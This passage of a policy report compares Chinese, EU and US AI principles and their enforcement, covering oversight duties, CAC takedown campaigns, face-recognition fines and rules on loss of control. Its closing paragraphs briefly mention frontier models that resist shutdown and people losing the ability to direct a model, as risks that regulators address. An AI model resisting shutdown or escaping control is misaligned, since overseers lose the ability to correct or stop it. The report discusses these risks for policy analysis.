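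European law is more precise than Chinese texts about who must oversee an AI system. The AI Act requires an employer that uses hiring software to assign oversight to someone with the training and authority to overrule it. The American order of 2020 makes the agency that uses a system responsible for overseeing it. But on frontier models, Western texts are about as vague as Chinese ones. The European Code of Practice treats loss of control as people losing the ability to direct a model, and "people" could mean the developer, its customers or a government.

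Translation choices can affect cultural interpretations of the principles. Fung and Etienne gave the third Chinese heading as "Tolerance and sharing" and linked it to Confucian harmony, while DigiChina used "inclusivity and sharing". The Chinese word, *baorong*, allows either translation, but the text under the heading covers industries, poorer regions and data monopolies. "Inclusivity" fits that text better and gives much less support to a Confucian reading.

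### From principle to rule

China and the EU both published their main principles in 2019 and then made parts of them binding, by different routes.

| Stage | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | Eight principles in 2019, ethical norms in 2021 | Seven requirements in 2019 |
| First binding rules specific to AI | Recommendation algorithms, 2022 | Bans on certain uses, February 2025 |
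| Check before release | Ethics committees for research; filing for services that can sway opinion | Mostly by the developer, against technical standards |
| Human oversight becomes binding | April 2026, as a test in ethics review | December 2027, for uses such as hiring |
| Loss of control | Non-binding safety framework | Duty to assess it for the largest models, since August 2025 |
| Main sanctions | Removal, suspension and fines | Withdrawal from the market, and fines of up to 7% of turnover |

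China issued several narrow rules quickly, while the EU spent years negotiating one broad law. Chinese officials can therefore respond to a new product within months, whereas the EU's slower process gives companies more notice and more chance to object but leaves people unprotected for longer. The US federal government has mostly relied on conditions in its own contracts.

### What regulators have punished

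In April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, began a campaign against illegal uses of AI. In the first phase it removed more than 14,000 AI products, including websites, apps and agents, as 王 (2026) reports in *Chinas Internetaufsicht zieht Bilanz der KI-Kampagne*. It also took down nine open-source datasets. The targets included unregistered large models, weak content filters and missing labels on AI-generated material. In the second phase, officials acted against more than 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). That phase targeted false information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation and harm to children.

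These are large numbers, but the CAC supplied them and neither account breaks them down by offence. It is unclear how many of the 14,000 products were unregistered, or how many models the CAC has refused to register. There would be little public evidence of a refusal, because the service would never launch. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) also describes tougher enforcement this year and attributes it to the labelling rules and new rules for particular sectors.

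The CAC also publishes individual cases. *Key Takeaways from the CAC's Latest Enforcement Cases* (HexCode, 2026) describes a property company in Chongqing that installed more than ten cameras and stored over 5,000 records of customers' faces. The company used the records for marketing without asking for separate consent. The regulator warned and fined the company and ordered it to change its practices. HexCode knew of no earlier published case that directly involved article 26 of China's privacy law, which had been in force since 2021.

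That article requires separate consent when cameras in public places collect images of faces for any purpose other than public security. The law used to punish the property company would therefore permit a police camera on the same street. It makes the same distinction between companies and the state as Fung and Etienne.

China has enforced its privacy rules with app bans and large fines. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues report that the Ministry of Public Security investigated 683 apps in 2019 and banned 100 of them that November. In 2022 the Cyberspace Administration of China fined the ride-hailing company Didi about 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) for breaking data laws.

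MERICS found much less evidence that ethical principles changed what companies did. Megvii was one of the few Chinese companies with an ethics committee, but a foreign expert it listed as a member said he had never joined. MERICS also linked Megvii to software for tracking ethnic minorities. The government asks such companies to respect fairness, but the police are among their best customers, and several surveillance projects required systems that could detect Uyghurs. A company that refused would lose the contract, and there is no penalty for breaking the fairness principle.

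MERICS published those findings in 2021, before ethics review became compulsory. Reviewers must now consider fairness, but there is little public evidence of how they treat projects for the police.

Western regulators have also punished misuse of face recognition, mostly under older laws. In 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview AI €30.5 million under EU privacy law. The American company had collected billions of photographs from the internet, and it argued that the law didn't apply to it. In December 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, obtained a five-year ban on the pharmacy chain Rite Aid using face recognition for surveillance, after the chain's system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters.

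Enforcement against frontier developers has barely begun anywhere. The European Commission has been able to fine them for only four months, and California's law has applied for less than a year. The most forceful known intervention, the US government's demand that Anthropic suspend access to a model, was not based on any published principle. The CAC's campaign was mostly about content, labels and registration. The newsletter AI Safety in China reported that China's first national standards on AI security also focused on current harms rather than risks from frontier models.

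### Three common claims

Chinese AI principles do address individual rights. The 2019 principles mention human rights and privacy, and the 2021 norms allow people to refuse an AI service. Some enforcement also protects individuals, as the Chongqing case shows. Where the state is concerned, however, the principles come much closer to ignoring individual rights. MERICS warns that "human rights" in the 2019 principles doesn't imply liberal democratic values, and that "societal security" puts stability, as the party defines it, before individual freedom.

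As a technical example, Hine and Floridi write that Chinese surveillance systems favour recall (the share of wanted people a system finds) over precision (the share of its alerts that are correct). Suppose cameras scan a million people, 100 of whom the police want. On a loose setting, the system finds 95 of them but also flags 1,905 innocent people. Recall is 95%, and precision is 95 ÷ 2,000, or about 5%. On a strict setting, it finds 60 wanted people and flags 20 innocent ones, so recall falls to 60% and precision rises to 75%. Officials who put public order first will choose the loose setting, and most of the people they stop will be innocent.

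Western governments don't always take the strict approach. Fung and Etienne cite a Carnegie Endowment study which found that 51% of advanced democracies used AI surveillance, compared with 37% of closed autocracies. Those figures don't show how intensively each country watches people or whether a court can stop it. The EU's record on individual rights is stronger than China's because EU rules bind the police. The US federal government has been a weaker example since January 2025, when it dropped its blueprint for an AI bill of rights.

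Two private Western lists written before 2023, the Asilomar principles and OpenAI's Charter, went further on superintelligence than anything from China. Western governments and their advisers did not go further than their Chinese counterparts in those years. China's expert committee mentioned risks from more advanced AI in 2019, when the EU group had left its examples of such risks in a footnote. The OECD named no such risk, and the White House limited its principles for regulators to narrow AI.

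Western governments took the lead in 2023 and 2024 with President Biden's executive order and the Seoul statement on severe risks, which China did not sign. But in July 2023, before the first AI summit, China's ambassador to the UN told the Security Council that AI must not become "a runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to stop it, according to MIRI.

Since 2025, how Chinese and Western principles compare on loss of control has depended on whether one looks at wording or legal duties. China's safety framework describes the risk more bluntly than any current US federal text, but only the EU and some American states legally require developers to prepare for it. Chinese companies have also promised less than the signatories at Seoul. Arcesati and Creemers found in *Chinese Assessments of AI* that Chinese policy prioritized managing risks, particularly undesirable content and other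 threats to the regime. The human control clause fits that priority, so it is weak evidence that leaders are worried about superintelligence. The framework's passages on models that resist shutdown are better evidence.

Nobody could be fined for ignoring the Chinese principles of 2019, the Chinese norms of 2021 or the EU guidelines. Regulators in China and the EU enforce later rules, which cover only some of the principles in these documents. The gap in enforcement was widest from 2022 to early 2025, when China had binding rules on algorithms and chatbots and the EU's AI Act did not yet apply. Even then, European authorities were using privacy law against AI companies.

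The EU and California can now enforce their AI principles, while the US federal government can enforce its own only on contractors. China still acts faster against unlabelled images, unregistered apps and forbidden content, but the EU has stronger rules on loss of control. A Shanghai laboratory can't be fined for ignoring the advice in China's safety framework on models that resist shutdown, but EU law would require it to assess that risk if it sold one of the largest models in the EU.
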